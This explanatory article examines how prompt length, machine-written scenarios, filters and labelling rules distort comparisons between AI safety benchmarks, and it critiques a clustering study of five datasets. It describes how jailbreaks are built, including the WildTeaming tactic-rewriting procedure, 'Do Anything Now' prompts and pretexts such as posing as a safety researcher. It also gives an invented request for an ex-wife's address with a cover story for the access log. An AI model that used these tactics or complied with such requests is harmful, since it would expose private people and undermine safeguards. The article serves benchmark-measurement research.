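# How prompt length and collection style can distort comparisons between AI safety benchmarks

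## What is being compared, and what could distort the comparison?

A safety benchmark is a standardised test of whether an AI system behaves harmfully. For language models, a tester usually sends the model a fixed collection of requests, many of which it ought to refuse, and a judge scores each response. The requests form the *prompt set*. The *scorer* is the judge, human or model, along with the rubric it follows and the threshold at which a response counts as unsafe. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, similarly define a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, paired the prompt sets of five benchmarks with one another's scorers and found that the share of responses counted as unsafe varied with both the prompts and the scorer.

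Prompts about the same harm can look very different. Here are two invented ones, both about exposing a private person's home address:

> Find my ex-wife's new home address.

> I handle delivery complaints for a furniture shop. My ex-wife moved out in March and has blocked my number, but she still orders from us. Company rules let me open a customer's record only when that customer has complained, and she hasn't. Write a query for our order database that returns the delivery address on her latest order, and suggest a reason I can enter in the access log so that nobody asks about it.

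The short prompt has 35 characters and the long one a little over 400. A careful reader would classify both as privacy prompts. But the long prompt also includes a furniture shop, a database, a workplace rule and a cover story, and any tool that sorts prompts by their text can use all of those details.

Analysts compare benchmarks for practical reasons, such as choosing a test suite or arguing that existing benchmarks leave a gap. Artificial Analysis had to decide which harms to cover when it built the index introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026), which combines four public evaluations with one of its own. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) advises AI teams to find and concentrate on harm categories that benchmarks under-represent. Outsiders often have to find such gaps themselves, because only 34% of the 210 safety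 benchmarks reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) came with an explicit account of their blind spots.

Audits also use benchmark scores. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an independent panel grades nine AI companies using evidence that includes results from four sources of benchmarks, one of which is Stanford's HELM Safety. Developers cite such scores in system cards, the reports they publish about their models. An error in the comparison can therefore affect a purchasing decision or a company's grade.

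### Three questions that analysts run together

"How do these two benchmarks differ on privacy?" can mean at least three things.

A comparison between safety benchmarks can be about *harm coverage*, or how each benchmark's prompts are spread over kinds of harm. Someone measures this by reading the prompts and counting how many fall under each kind.

The comparison can also be about what the makers count as harm. The evidence for that is their *harm taxonomy* (the list of categories they use to label prompts or responses) and the definitions behind it. Taxonomies differ a good deal. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, notes that the field has not fully agreed on how to define the categories and that research groups often use their own. Translating one taxonomy into another takes judgment. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) mapped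 the labels of many datasets onto six common categories. One Hausa dataset had a single label for offensiveness that covered both hate speech and harassment, so the researchers recorded it under both.

Finally, the question can be how safely models respond to privacy prompts. Answering it requires model responses and a scorer, not just the prompts.

An answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. For example, a benchmark may contain very few privacy prompts because its makers think privacy is unimportant, or because they had few such prompts available. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, on capabilities as well as safety, and found that 12.3% took their test items only from readily accessible datasets, while another 27% did so in part. In safety benchmarks built this way, the mix of harms may reflect which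 prompts were easy to get.

Benchmarks can also use the same label for different tests. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared benchmarks in ten harm categories and found that the benchmarks' safety rankings of models agreed least on privacy. They matched the categories by name, and they caution that prompts under the same name may not test the same thing. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct groups, some asking for operational plans and others for role-play in a story.

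In measurement theory, a *construct* is the property that a benchmark is meant to measure, as opposed to the score it produces. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of one safety benchmark, describes a score that no longer tracks its construct as having lost "construct validity". Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing of interest. Validity therefore depends on the claim, so a count of privacy prompts can be excellent evidence about harm coverage but poor evidence about anything else.

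### Where an artefact can enter

Suppose two prompt sets each contain 1,000 prompts, 300 of them about privacy. The privacy prompts all have fewer than 100 characters in one set and more than 700 in the other. Both sets are still 30% privacy prompts, because a correct count describes the prompts accurately whatever their length.

Length can still distort the comparison at two points. The first is counting. Few analysts read tens of thousands of prompts by hand, so most use a classifier or a clustering program. If the program files short privacy prompts under privacy but files long ones under fraud or cybercrime because of the surrounding story, the second set will seem to have far fewer than 300 privacy prompts, and length will be part of the reason for the miscount.

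The comparison can also go wrong after the counting, when an analyst has the right count but reads it as evidence about something else, such as the benchmark makers' idea of harm or the safety of a model that did well on the test. A better classifier won't fix this, because the mistake is in the inference. Scores can be misread in the same way. If models refuse fewer of the 700-character prompts, the analyst may conclude that the second benchmark contains worse privacy harms, when perhaps the models handle long requests differently whatever the subject.

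### Confounds, and a small causal diagram

A *confound* is a factor that varies along with the one under study and can produce the same apparent effect. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary study in which people with healthy gums own more bookshelves. Bookshelves have no protective effect on gums, but people with higher incomes and more education tend to own more books and see a dentist more often, so social position produces both the bookshelves and the healthy gums.

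Epidemiologists draw such situations as diagrams in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. For a comparison of prompt sets, a plausible diagram has these arrows:

- from the data source to the length of the prompts, to their wording and to the mix of harms in them;
- from the harm in a prompt to the output of the measuring tool (the label or cluster that the prompt receives), which is the arrow the analyst cares about;
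- from length and wording to the output of the same tool;
- from the harm to the length, since some harmful requests take more words to make.

Suppose one source is a web form that accepts 100 characters and attracts mostly insults, and another is a program that writes long office scenarios, mostly about customer data. Length and type of harm will be correlated in the combined data even though neither caused the other. A tool that responded only to length would still separate most of the insults from most of the privacy requests, so it would seem to be sorting prompts by harm. Bashir and colleagues call this kind of connection a backdoor path. It runs from the harm back to the data source, and from there through length to the tool.

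Under their simple definition, a confounder is a common cause, which here is the data source. Length counts as a confounder under their more exact definition, which covers any variable in a smallest sufficient set of variables to adjust for. Comparing only prompts of similar length closes the path through length but leaves the path through wording open, so correcting for length alone may not be enough.

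These arrows are all assumptions. Bashir and colleagues stress that causal inference rests on assumptions that data alone cannot prove. A diagram is useful because it shows those assumptions, so others can object to them. Someone who thinks that the harm never affects the length can remove the last arrow and will then analyse the data differently.

### Three roles that length can play

In the diagram, length could be a confound, a consequence of the harm, or part of what the benchmark measures, and the right way to handle it depends on which of these it is.

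Prompt length is a confound when it depends on the source of the prompts and is unrelated to the harm. The form's 100-character limit creates this problem because the same people with the same intentions would have written more if they had more space. In such cases, the analyst should adjust for length, for instance by comparing prompts of similar length.

Some harmful requests cannot be made briefly. Someone who wants a model to pull names and phone numbers out of a medical record has to paste in the record. In such cases the harm makes the prompt long, and the length then affects the tool. Prompt length is then a *mediator*, a link in the chain between cause and effect. An analyst who adjusts for it removes some of the real difference between the harms along with the distortion. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for applied researchers, makes the general point that a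 third variable can be a mediator, a confounder or something else, depending on how it relates to the cause and the outcome, so researchers have to commit to a causal model before they analyse anything.

Some benchmarks need longer prompts because context can be part of the construct, and context takes words. For example, a benchmark might test whether a model notices a harmful purpose scattered through a long and mostly ordinary message. It would no longer test that if each prompt were cut to one line. Privacy benchmarks may often need context too, because whether it is harmful to reveal an address depends on who is asking and why. The man who types the short prompt above might need to send his ex-wife court papers. In the long prompt, the blocked number and the false log entry make the harm hard to deny, and four hundred characters of padding would not provide that context. Artificial Analysis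 left data privacy out of the first version of its index on the ground that context plays a large role there.

Length can play all three roles in a single prompt set. Some of its privacy prompts may be long because a program wrote them that way, others because they contain a document, and others because the makers wanted the context. A correlation between length and harm can't distinguish these cases, so an analyst has to know how the prompts were written.

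Filtering prompts can also create a link between length and severity. Suppose the two are unrelated in a large pool of candidate prompts, and the benchmark's makers keep a prompt if it is either richly detailed or about an obviously grave harm. Every short prompt they keep will then be about a grave harm, while the long ones will vary in severity. Inclusion in the benchmark is a *collider*, an effect with two causes, and those causes will be associated among the included prompts.

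### Embeddings, clusters and the silhouette score

Many comparisons use a language model trained to turn each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings, so the analyst can compare prompts by arithmetic. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings treated as arrows, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way.

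*ExpGuard* (2026), a content-moderation project for specialised domains, used this measure to argue that its dataset was new. It embedded all the dataset's prompts and looked for the closest matches in three older datasets. The overlap was 5.1% with WildGuardMix, 5.7% with SALAD-Bench and 18.6% with BeaverTails. *ExpGuard* attributed the higher figure to a common source, since both its dataset and BeaverTails drew on the HH-RLHF collection. That explanation is reasonable, and it illustrates the first arrow in the diagram, from the data source to the text. The low figures are harder to interpret, because new subject matter would produce them, but so might familiar subject matter in a different style.

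The other program does the *clustering*, which means sorting the embeddings into groups whose members lie closer to one another than to members of other groups. In the widely used k-means method, the analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and the program places k provisional centres among the points. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until little changes. The groups have no names, so a person or another model reads a few prompts from each and supplies a label such as "privacy".

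To judge the result, analysts often use the *silhouette score*. For a single prompt i, let a(i) be its average distance from the other prompts in its own cluster, and b(i) its average distance from the prompts in the nearest other cluster. Then

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i)).

Two cases show how it behaves:

- With a = 2 and b = 5, s = (5 − 2) / 5 = 0.6, and the prompt sits well inside its own cluster.
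- With a = 4 and b = 3, s = (3 − 4) / 4 = −0.25, and the prompt lies closer to the neighbouring cluster than to its own.

The score for a whole clustering is the average of the scores for all prompts. It runs from −1 to 1. By a common rule of thumb, an average above 0.7 is strong, above 0.5 is reasonable, and above 0.25 is weak.

The silhouette formula uses only distances, so it measures how well separated the groups are, not why they are separated. Suppose a thousand prompts all ask for somebody's home address, half of them written like the short example above and half like the long one. If the embeddings reflect length, or the office setting that comes with it, k-means with k = 2 may well split the prompts along that line and get a high silhouette score. A reader of the resulting map would then see two kinds of harm where there is one. Bennion and colleagues, who used embeddings and k-means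 to compare five safety benchmarks, named prompt length as a possible confound.

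## Why do safety benchmarks differ in length, wording and labels?

Bennion and colleagues compared BeaverTails, Aegis 2.0, AILuminate, WildGuardMix and a dataset from the company Gretel. Language models wrote most of the prompts in WildGuardMix and Gretel's set, where the median prompt has more than 700 characters. In each of the other three, the median is no more than 136. The difference in length may come from how the prompts were made, but five datasets are too few to establish this.

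Calling all five "benchmarks" is also slightly imprecise. MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium, built AILuminate to grade chatbots. The other four were built mainly as training data for chatbots or for moderation models, which screen what users and chatbots write.

### Where the prompts came from

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) takes its prompts from red-teaming dialogues, in which people try to provoke a chatbot into a harmful answer. It keeps only the first question of each dialogue, with context added where the question seemed too terse or incomplete. The prompts average 13.61 words. A small language model, Alpaca-7B, answered each prompt several times. The larger release has 333,963 labelled rows but only 16,851 different prompts, so each prompt appears in about twenty rows on average. Sampling rows without removing repeated prompts gives extra weight to the prompts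 with the most answers and annotations.

The chip company NVIDIA built Aegis 2.0 from prompts in four collections that others had published: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a set of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks (prompts worded to get a model to ignore its safety training), Do-Not-Answer, and AART. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes these prompts as coming from real-world interactions, in contrast to synthetic prompts. That description fits the jailbreaks better than AART, whose name stands for AI-assisted red-teaming.

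WildGuardMix is mostly synthetic. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) used language models to write plain harmful prompts in 13 categories and harmless prompts that look dangerous or touch on sensitive subjects. Many prompts of both kinds were then reworded as jailbreaks. The rest of the dataset came from logs of real conversations and from older datasets written by paid annotators. By the paper's counts, about 87% of the 86,759 items in the training set are synthetic, and about 2% are prompts from real users.

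*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLCommons bought prompts from three suppliers, who wrote roughly equal numbers and spread them evenly over 12 hazards and two kinds of user. A "naive" user asks directly for something harmful, while a "knowledgeable" user has some idea of how safety training works and offers a misleading excuse, such as being an AI-safety researcher. The prompts had to be new, although suppliers could produce variants of a new "seed" prompt if they handed over the template, and could use language models if they declared it. Fifteen volunteers then checked 30 to 50 prompts each for realism.

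Gretel (2024) used openly licensed models, including ones from the Granite, Qwen and Mistral families, to generate 8,361 triplets of a prompt, a response and a safe response. Each entry also has safety scores, a judge's reasoning and an estimate of the probability of harm.

| Dataset | Source of prompts | Filters and checks | Labeller | Taxonomy | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | First questions of red-teaming dialogues | Added context for terse questions; quality team rechecks labels | Over 70 crowdworkers | 14 overlapping categories | 16,851 prompts; 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs | Training for alignment and moderation |
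| Aegis 2.0 | Four published collections | Audits of 10–15% of each batch of labels | 12 annotators; three language models for responses | 12 core and 9 finer categories, several allowed | 34,248 items | Training moderation models for commercial use |
| WildGuardMix | Mostly language models; some chat logs and older hand-written sets | Moderation tool on chat logs; GPT-4 check on responses | GPT-4 for most training items; three people per test item | 13 categories | 86,759 training items; 1,725 test pairs | Training and testing a moderation model |
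| AILuminate | Three hired suppliers | Novelty rule; realism spot checks | Hazard fixed by quota; a group of models judges responses | 12 hazards, one per prompt | 24,000 prompts | Grading chatbots |
| Gretel's set | Language models | Curation; safety scores | A judge, with written reasoning | Various risk categories | 8,361 triplets | Alignment, testing and benchmarking |

BeaverTails, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix all draw on conversations that Anthropic published, and WildGuardMix also contains prompts from the first version of Aegis. If two of these datasets cover similar harms, that may be because they share prompts.

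Safety datasets often reuse entries from older ones. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to 17 December 2024. Of the 59 that appeared in 2024, 34 took some or all of their entries from older datasets, compared with 10 of the 43 from 2023. The review is now two years old, so these figures may not hold for the newest datasets.

### How construction choices mark the text

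The clearest example is the template, a sentence with blanks that a program fills from a list. In the same review, 26 of the 144 datasets (18%) consisted of templates and their expansions. One of them, HolisticBias, combines 26 sentence templates with around 600 descriptive terms to make about 459,800 test cases. Prompts from the same template share most of their words and have nearly the same length, so they sit close together in any map based on text. If a builder uses one template for privacy and another for fraud, a program can separate the privacy prompts from the fraud prompts by the template alone.

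Scenario-writing also makes prompts longer. When a developer instructs a language model to write realistic and varied harmful requests, the model makes them realistic by adding details such as a job, a workplace and a reason for asking, like the furniture shop in the longer of the two invented privacy prompts. To add variety, it then changes the shop to a clinic or a bank but keeps the harm the same.

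Machine-written prompts don't have to be long, though. Röttger and colleagues say that a set of 200 harmful questions generated by GPT-3.5 resembles the hand-written SimpleSafetyTests. They count 21 fully synthetic datasets among the 102 released since the start of 2023, and these vary in size and scope much as human-written ones do. The instructions a model receives probably matter more than the fact that a model wrote the prompts. About half of the 144 datasets are hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them, and those prompts will reflect their writers' habits.

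*Adversarial rewording* turns a plain request into a jailbreak. For WildGuardMix, Rao and colleagues used an automated procedure called WildTeaming, which goes roughly like this:

1. A moderation tool searches logs of real conversations for potentially harmful requests.
2. GPT-4 separates what each user wanted from the tactics the user tried, and the tactics go into a pool.
3. For each plain prompt, a program draws between two and seven tactics at random.
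4. A language model rewrites the prompt so that it uses them.

Rewritten prompts keep the underlying request but add several layers of other text. They make up nearly half of the items in the training set.

Rao and colleagues balanced their rewritten prompts, with 15,778 harmful and 15,750 harmless, so that a classifier trained on them cannot use the jailbreak style as a sign of harm. This balance does not help an analyst who pools WildGuardMix with BeaverTails, because most BeaverTails prompts are short questions and the style therefore indicates which dataset a prompt came from.

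Even within WildGuardMix, the other sources are not balanced in this way. By the paper's counts, about 73% of the plain synthetic prompts are harmful, compared with 22% of prompts from the older annotator-written datasets. A tool that learned to recognise who or what wrote a prompt could therefore use that as a clue to whether the prompt is harmful.

One of the paper's experiments suggests how much the source of prompts can matter. Rao and colleagues retrained their moderation model without the prompts from real users, which make up only about 2% of the training items. Its F1 score on ToxicChat, a test made of real users' prompts, dropped by 10.3 points. The F1 score runs here from 0 to 100 and falls both when a tool misses harmful prompts and when it flags harmless ones. The other 98% of the data evidently did not make up for the missing prompts. Style may not explain the whole drop, because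 real users also ask about different things.

"How to kill a Python process?" can look violent, but it is a harmless question about stopping a computer program. Rao and colleagues included thousands of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones or discuss sensitive subjects. These prompts are useful for catching models that refuse too much. If an analyst clusters the whole dataset, however, a few of them may well land among the violent prompts and make the dataset's coverage of violence look larger than it is.

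#### Filters and duplicates

A toxicity filter selects prompts by how openly harmful they sound. WildGuardMix used OpenAI's Moderation API to find candidate real-user prompts and to label them as harmful or harmless. In tests by Rao and colleagues, the same tool scored only 12.1 on their own test set. When a test set has a fairly even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, a score that low means the tool missed most of the harmful ones. The harmful prompts it picked out of the chat logs therefore probably lean towards blunt wording, and some of the prompts it labelled harmless may be harmful.

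Deduplication can change the balance of harms in a benchmark. A program usually compares prompts by their words or embeddings and keeps one from each group of close matches. This removes the most prompts from harms that people ask about in stock phrases. In a pool of twenty privacy prompts requesting a stranger's address and twenty fraud scenarios, the privacy prompts might shrink to three while all the fraud scenarios remain because each has its own setting. MLCommons limited this problem in AILuminate by combining its rule against repeats with a fixed quota for each hazard, so suppliers had to replace any prompts they removed.

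### Cue words and near-duplicates in AdvBench and HarmBench

AdvBench and HarmBench are widely used collections of harmful requests, and other safety datasets have borrowed from both. Golchin and Wetter (2026) audited them in *Intent Laundering*. They first looked for repetition by listing the 40 most frequent words and the 40 most frequent two-word and three-word phrases in the combined text.

The lists of requests are full of *triggering cues*, expressions with obvious negative or sensitive overtones. Some, such as "commit suicide" and "steal confidential information", have those overtones by nature. Others, such as "without getting caught", are made of ordinary words and take on those overtones when they appear in a harmful request. Models refused far fewer of the requests once the cues were removed.

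The second part of the audit measured duplication within each dataset. Golchin and Wetter scored the similarity of every pair of prompts and counted a prompt as unique if all its scores fell below a threshold they chose. Since there is no agreed threshold, they ran the same check on GSM8K, a collection of maths problems, for comparison. They cut GSM8K down to the size of each safety dataset because a larger dataset has more chances to contain near-copies.

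Over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts are near-identical to another at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% are at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of its prompts are unique, compared with nearly 94% of the maths problems. HarmBench has far fewer duplicates, 16% at 0.85, but this is still over four times the 3.5% in the maths sample compared with it.

The figures at 0.95 similarity are hard to dismiss. Those at 0.85 are less certain, since two prompts may be close because they both ask for a step-by-step tutorial, even if the crimes are different. Golchin and Wetter treat close matches as repeats of one malicious intent, and their examples support this in some cases, but a similarity score alone can't show it for all of them. Either explanation is a problem for anyone mapping harms. If the prompts repeat one intent, the dataset covers less than its size suggests, and if they share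 only a framing, that framing is influencing the measurement.

Golchin and Wetter also argue that the blunt wording makes these datasets unrealistic, because real attackers hide what they want. This is persuasive for skilled attackers, but AILuminate's naive user is designed to ask openly, and a safety test has good reason to include such people. Whether blunt wording is an artefact therefore depends on whom the benchmark is meant to represent.

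### What a label describes, and who assigns it

Suppose two teams start with exactly the same prompts. They can still publish different harm counts, because annotation is a separate cause of difference.

Benchmarks disagree partly because some choose the label before the prompt is written and others choose it afterwards. An AILuminate supplier had a quota for each hazard and wrote prompts to fill it. In Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails, annotators sorted existing prompts into categories. AILuminate's 24,000 prompts are therefore split evenly, with 2,000 for each of the 12 hazards, regardless of what people ask chatbots in practice.

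Those equal quotas make AILuminate useful for checking how well clustering works. MLCommons embedded the prompts, divided them into 13 clusters with k-means, and asked GPT-4 to name each cluster. GPT-4 named two clusters "violent crimes" and two "intellectual property", so there were at most eleven different names for the twelve hazards. At least one hazard therefore had no cluster named after it, even though it had as many prompts as the others.

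The unit of annotation makes a bigger difference. AILuminate would label the earlier example, "Find my ex-wife's new home address," only as a privacy prompt. BeaverTails doesn't label the prompt by itself. Crowdworkers read it together with Alpaca-7B's answer and call the pair safe only if it is "risk-neutral" in all 14 categories. The pair may be safe if the model declines and suggests a lawyer, but it is a privacy violation, and perhaps something else as well, if the model explains how to trace the woman. The same prompt can have both results in different rows, so the number of privacy labels in BeaverTails depends partly on how often Alpaca-7B complied.

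Aegis 2.0's annotators labelled whole conversations, and the researchers gave each prompt the majority verdict, safe or unsafe. A harmless-looking question that drew a harmful answer could therefore be labelled unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues argue that a prompt which elicits harm should count as unsafe. That may be sensible for building a filter, but a count of what users ask about would then depend partly on the answers they received.

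When people had judged a conversation unsafe, Ghosh and colleagues had three language models vote on whether the response itself was harmful. Copying the conversation's label onto the response would have marked a polite refusal to help with a bomb as unsafe. The team also trained a moderation model on copied labels. Its F1 score for harmful responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.5 on two tests, which they describe as chance level, compared with at least 0.75 when the models' votes supplied the labels.

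AILuminate assigns each prompt to one hazard, but annotators judge the response against all the hazards and need not say which one it violated. A response that fails on a privacy prompt may therefore be unsafe for a reason unrelated to privacy.

#### One label or several

BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0 let an item belong to several categories, so their percentages can add up to more than 100 and must be converted before they can be compared with AILuminate's. The categories also overlap. Ji and colleagues report a correlation of 0.408 between the discrimination and hate speech labels in BeaverTails. The long prompt about the furniture shop could count as privacy, fraud and criminal planning. Longer prompts contain more to label, so allowing several labels may itself create a correlation between prompt length and the number of harms counted.

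Reducing several labels to one requires choosing which to keep. For Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues published the distribution of harms in two ways. One version counts only the category that most annotators picked, with ties broken at random, while the other counts every category that at least one annotator picked. The first will tend to hide harms that usually occur alongside other harms.

#### Doubtful cases and different raters

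The teams also had different rules for doubtful items. AILuminate's guidance leans towards labelling truly ambiguous content benign. BeaverTails counts a question-answer pair as safe only if it poses no risk in any category. Aegis 2.0 has a third label, "Needs Caution", which was the majority verdict on 3,840 of the 29,048 human-annotated items. The researchers treated those items as safe when they trained their models, which makes 52% of the human-annotated data unsafe. Treating them as unsafe would have raised the figure to 65%.

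People disagree even when they follow the same instructions. Three annotators labelled each item in WildGuardMix's test set, and Rao and colleagues report their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Harm seems to be harder to judge than refusal, since kappa was 0.72 for whether a response was a refusal, but 0.55 for whether a prompt was harmful and 0.50 for whether a response was harmful.

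Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the training set, then checked it on 500 items that people had also labelled. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 92% of the prompt labels, 95% of the refusal labels and 82% of the labels for harmful responses. They took this as confirmation that GPT-4's labels were high quality, and the labels may well be good enough for training a moderation model.

Comparing datasets also requires knowing the direction of the errors, which an agreement rate doesn't show. GPT-4 and the human majority disagreed on 18% of responses. If the errors were split evenly, the overall share of responses labelled harmful would barely change. If they all went the same way, two datasets with identical text could differ by 18 percentage points in that share only because a model labelled one and people labelled the other.

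## What did a clustering of five safety benchmarks find?

Bennion and colleagues sorted prompts from the five benchmarks into six clusters, which they interpreted as six kinds of harm. They reported that Gretel's dataset concentrates on privacy and WildGuardMix on self-harm. Those two datasets also have by far the longest prompts, so the result could partly reflect how their makers wrote the prompts.

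### From five datasets to one map

The study turned the prompts into a labelled map in six steps:

1. The researchers took opening prompts with a "harmful" flag from each dataset, pooled them and removed duplicates.
2. They dropped prompts of unusual length.
3. An embedding model, either MiniLM or MPNet, produced an embedding of each prompt.
4. A program called UMAP, or an older one called t-SNE, reduced each embedding to two numbers, so that every prompt became a point on a flat map.
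5. K-means divided the points into clusters.
6. GPT-4 read a few prompts from each cluster and named it.

The filters in the first step come from Jonathan Bennion's conference talk on his and his colleagues' work. Keeping only harmful prompts was sensible because it excluded the harmless prompts in WildGuardMix that resemble harmful ones. But BeaverTails labels each question together with its answer, so whether a question passed the filter may have depended on Alpaca-7B's reply.

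UMAP links each prompt to its nearest neighbours among the embeddings (30 in the version the team chose). It then arranges all the points on a plane, keeping linked points close together and unlinked ones apart as far as possible.

The team tried 16 combinations of embedding model, dimension-reduction method, method setting and distance measure. Several had silhouette scores too close to tell apart, so the team picked the fastest of these, which used MiniLM, UMAP and Euclidean distance and scored 0.470 ± 0.024.

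Bennion and colleagues used two methods to choose the number of clusters. The elbow method adds up the squared distances from the points to their cluster centres. This total shrinks as the number of clusters grows, so the analyst looks for the number after which it shrinks much more slowly, which here was five. The silhouette score was highest, at 0.455, with six clusters. They chose six, partly because the long list of categories in Aegis 2.0 had led them to expect many clusters, and concluded that the prompts naturally fall into six categories of harm. This conclusion is too strong, because k-means returns however many clusters the analyst requests, and the boundaries would have been different with five.

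### How the clusters got their names

GPT-4 named each cluster using the Aegis 2.0 taxonomy, based on four prompts from around the cluster's centre. The paper lists only five names for the six clusters: hate, suicide and self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy, and criminal planning. Its description of the map also mentions controlled substances, which Bennion confirmed in a talk was the sixth.

The cluster names were based on 24 prompts from a pool that was meant to hold at least 8,175. The list of possible names is a bigger problem than the small sample, because every specific option on it is a kind of harm. Even a cluster of long office scenarios or role-play jailbreaks would have received a harm label unless GPT-4 had picked "Other", which it never did. Bennion and colleagues got consistent names when they repeated the labelling, and other language models gave nearly the same ones. But this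 agreement covers only the 24 prompts, so it is little evidence about what the thousands of others have in common.

A harm can also be common in the data without having its own cluster. Rao and colleagues counted 5,566 synthetic training items about misinformation in WildGuardMix, yet none of the six clusters has that name. AILuminate covers 12 hazards in equal numbers, so at least six of them could not have had a cluster to themselves. The lack of a cluster for a harm is therefore a weak reason for the next benchmark to cover it.

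### Checking the map against the makers' own counts

WildGuardMix's supposed emphasis on self-harm is hard to reconcile with its creators' figures. The category closest to self-harm, which covers mental-health crises and over-reliance on AI, has 1,813 synthetic training items, about 4% of the roughly 43,000 harmful ones. The two categories for private and sensitive information together have 5,600, or about 13%. Some self-harm prompts may be among the 7,653 items labelled only as "other harms", but the categorised items show no emphasis on self-harm. The test set doesn't either, because Rao and colleagues spread its categories roughly evenly.

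Ghosh and colleagues, who built Aegis 2.0, also examined the topics in WildGuardMix and concluded that suicide and self-harm were "not well represented" there. This is nearly the opposite of the clustering result, although Shaona Ghosh is an author of both papers. Their evidence is less clear than their conclusion, because they list mental health among the topics common to Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix.

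WildGuardMix might supply most of the self-harm cluster even if self-harm is a small part of WildGuardMix, which would reconcile the findings, but only if the other benchmarks have even less of it. AILuminate gives suicide and self-harm one prompt in twelve, or about 8%, so a sample from it should contain roughly twice as many such prompts as an equal-sized sample from WildGuardMix.

Alternatively, the cluster may contain many WildGuardMix prompts about other subjects, grouped together because they share a style. In the talk, Bennion said that the long prompts left after the length filter ended up more or less in their own area of the map. This would happen if length or style shaped the map, but also if the long prompts had unusual subjects. A table of prompt counts by benchmark and cluster, with hand-checked samples, would help decide between these explanations, but the paper instead presents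 the result as a map coloured by benchmark.

The privacy result for Gretel's dataset is harder to check. Bennion and colleagues describe the dataset as a resource for evaluating privacy guarantees in synthetic data, but Gretel describes it as safety-alignment data "across various risk categories". The dataset could still be mostly about privacy, so the finding may be right, but the paper's description of the dataset does not support it.

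### Prompt length and what it might mean

The paper's most reliable result is the difference in prompt length, which anyone with the same data can check by counting characters. The median prompt is between 55 and 136 characters long in three of the benchmarks and more than 700 in the other two, Gretel's dataset and WildGuardMix.

Both findings about emphasis concern the two benchmarks with long prompts, so length is an obvious possible explanation. It can't be the whole explanation, because the two benchmarks reportedly concentrate in different clusters. Something else must separate them, which could be the harms they cover or different styles of machine-written text.

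Bennion and colleagues plotted the prompt lengths and named them as a possible confound, but they didn't repeat the clustering on prompts of similar length. If, for example, the privacy cluster still consisted mainly of Gretel's prompts when every prompt had between 200 and 400 characters, length could hardly be the reason. Without such a test, the paper doesn't indicate how much length affected the clusters.

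Instead, the researchers suggest that short prompts target specific vulnerabilities, while long ones test how models behave in nuanced, real-world scenarios. The only support they cite for this interpretation is an unpublished essay on the ethics of benchmarking, and they didn't rate any prompts for nuance or realism.

WildGuardMix gives some reason for doubt, because much of the extra text in its jailbreaks is there to disguise a plain request. One example in the paper by Rao and colleagues opens with a creative writer who wants to explore darker themes in a mystery novel. Real users do try such tactics, but a cover story doesn't necessarily make the underlying request more nuanced.

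### What a length filter removes

Before clustering, the researchers pooled the data and removed prompts whose length was more than three standard deviations from the mean. Because the cutoff was the same for every benchmark, a benchmark with long prompts will usually lose more of them.

Removing long prompts can change a benchmark's apparent harm coverage. For example, two benchmarks might each have 1,000 prompts, 300 of them about privacy. In the first, every prompt is short, so the filter removes nothing and privacy stays at 30%. In the second, the only prompts over the cutoff are 100 privacy prompts that contain a pasted medical record. Removing them leaves 200 privacy prompts out of 900, or 22%, so the second benchmark appears to cover privacy less than the first. Drawing equal-sized samples from both afterward would hide the missing prompts without correcting the altered mix.

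A three-standard-deviation rule can remove a small percentage of the pool but a much larger percentage of a single benchmark. By Cantelli's inequality, at most a tenth of the pooled prompts can lie that far above the pool's mean. In a pool of five equal-sized benchmarks, a tenth of the prompts is equivalent to half of one benchmark, though real losses would normally be far smaller.

Jailbreaks tend to be longer than plain prompts and are more common for some harms than others, so a length filter could change the mix of harms in a dataset. By Rao and colleagues' counts, jailbreaks make up 60% of WildGuardMix's items about individuals' private information, 32% of those about mental-health crises and 21% of those with sexual content. If a filter removed one in ten jailbreaks and no plain prompts, WildGuardMix would lose about 6% of its items about private information but only 3% of those about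 mental health. That would shift the dataset slightly towards self-harm, the direction that Bennion and colleagues report, but by far too little to explain their result.

Benchmarks with a short median prompt length can lose prompts too, because a benchmark made up mostly of one-line questions can still have a few very long ones. The dataset page *Aegis AI Content Safety Dataset 2.0* lists prompts of up to 18,500 characters.

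Bennion and colleagues considered a stricter rule based on the *interquartile range*, the spread of the middle half of the data, but chose the looser one to keep more of the long prompts, which probably limited the damage. After filtering, the pool still had a median of 157 characters and a mean of about 454, because a minority of long prompts pulled the mean up. The paper doesn't report how many prompts each benchmark lost or which harms the removed prompts were about, so readers can't tell how much the filter changed the mix.

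### Why the silhouette score does not identify harms

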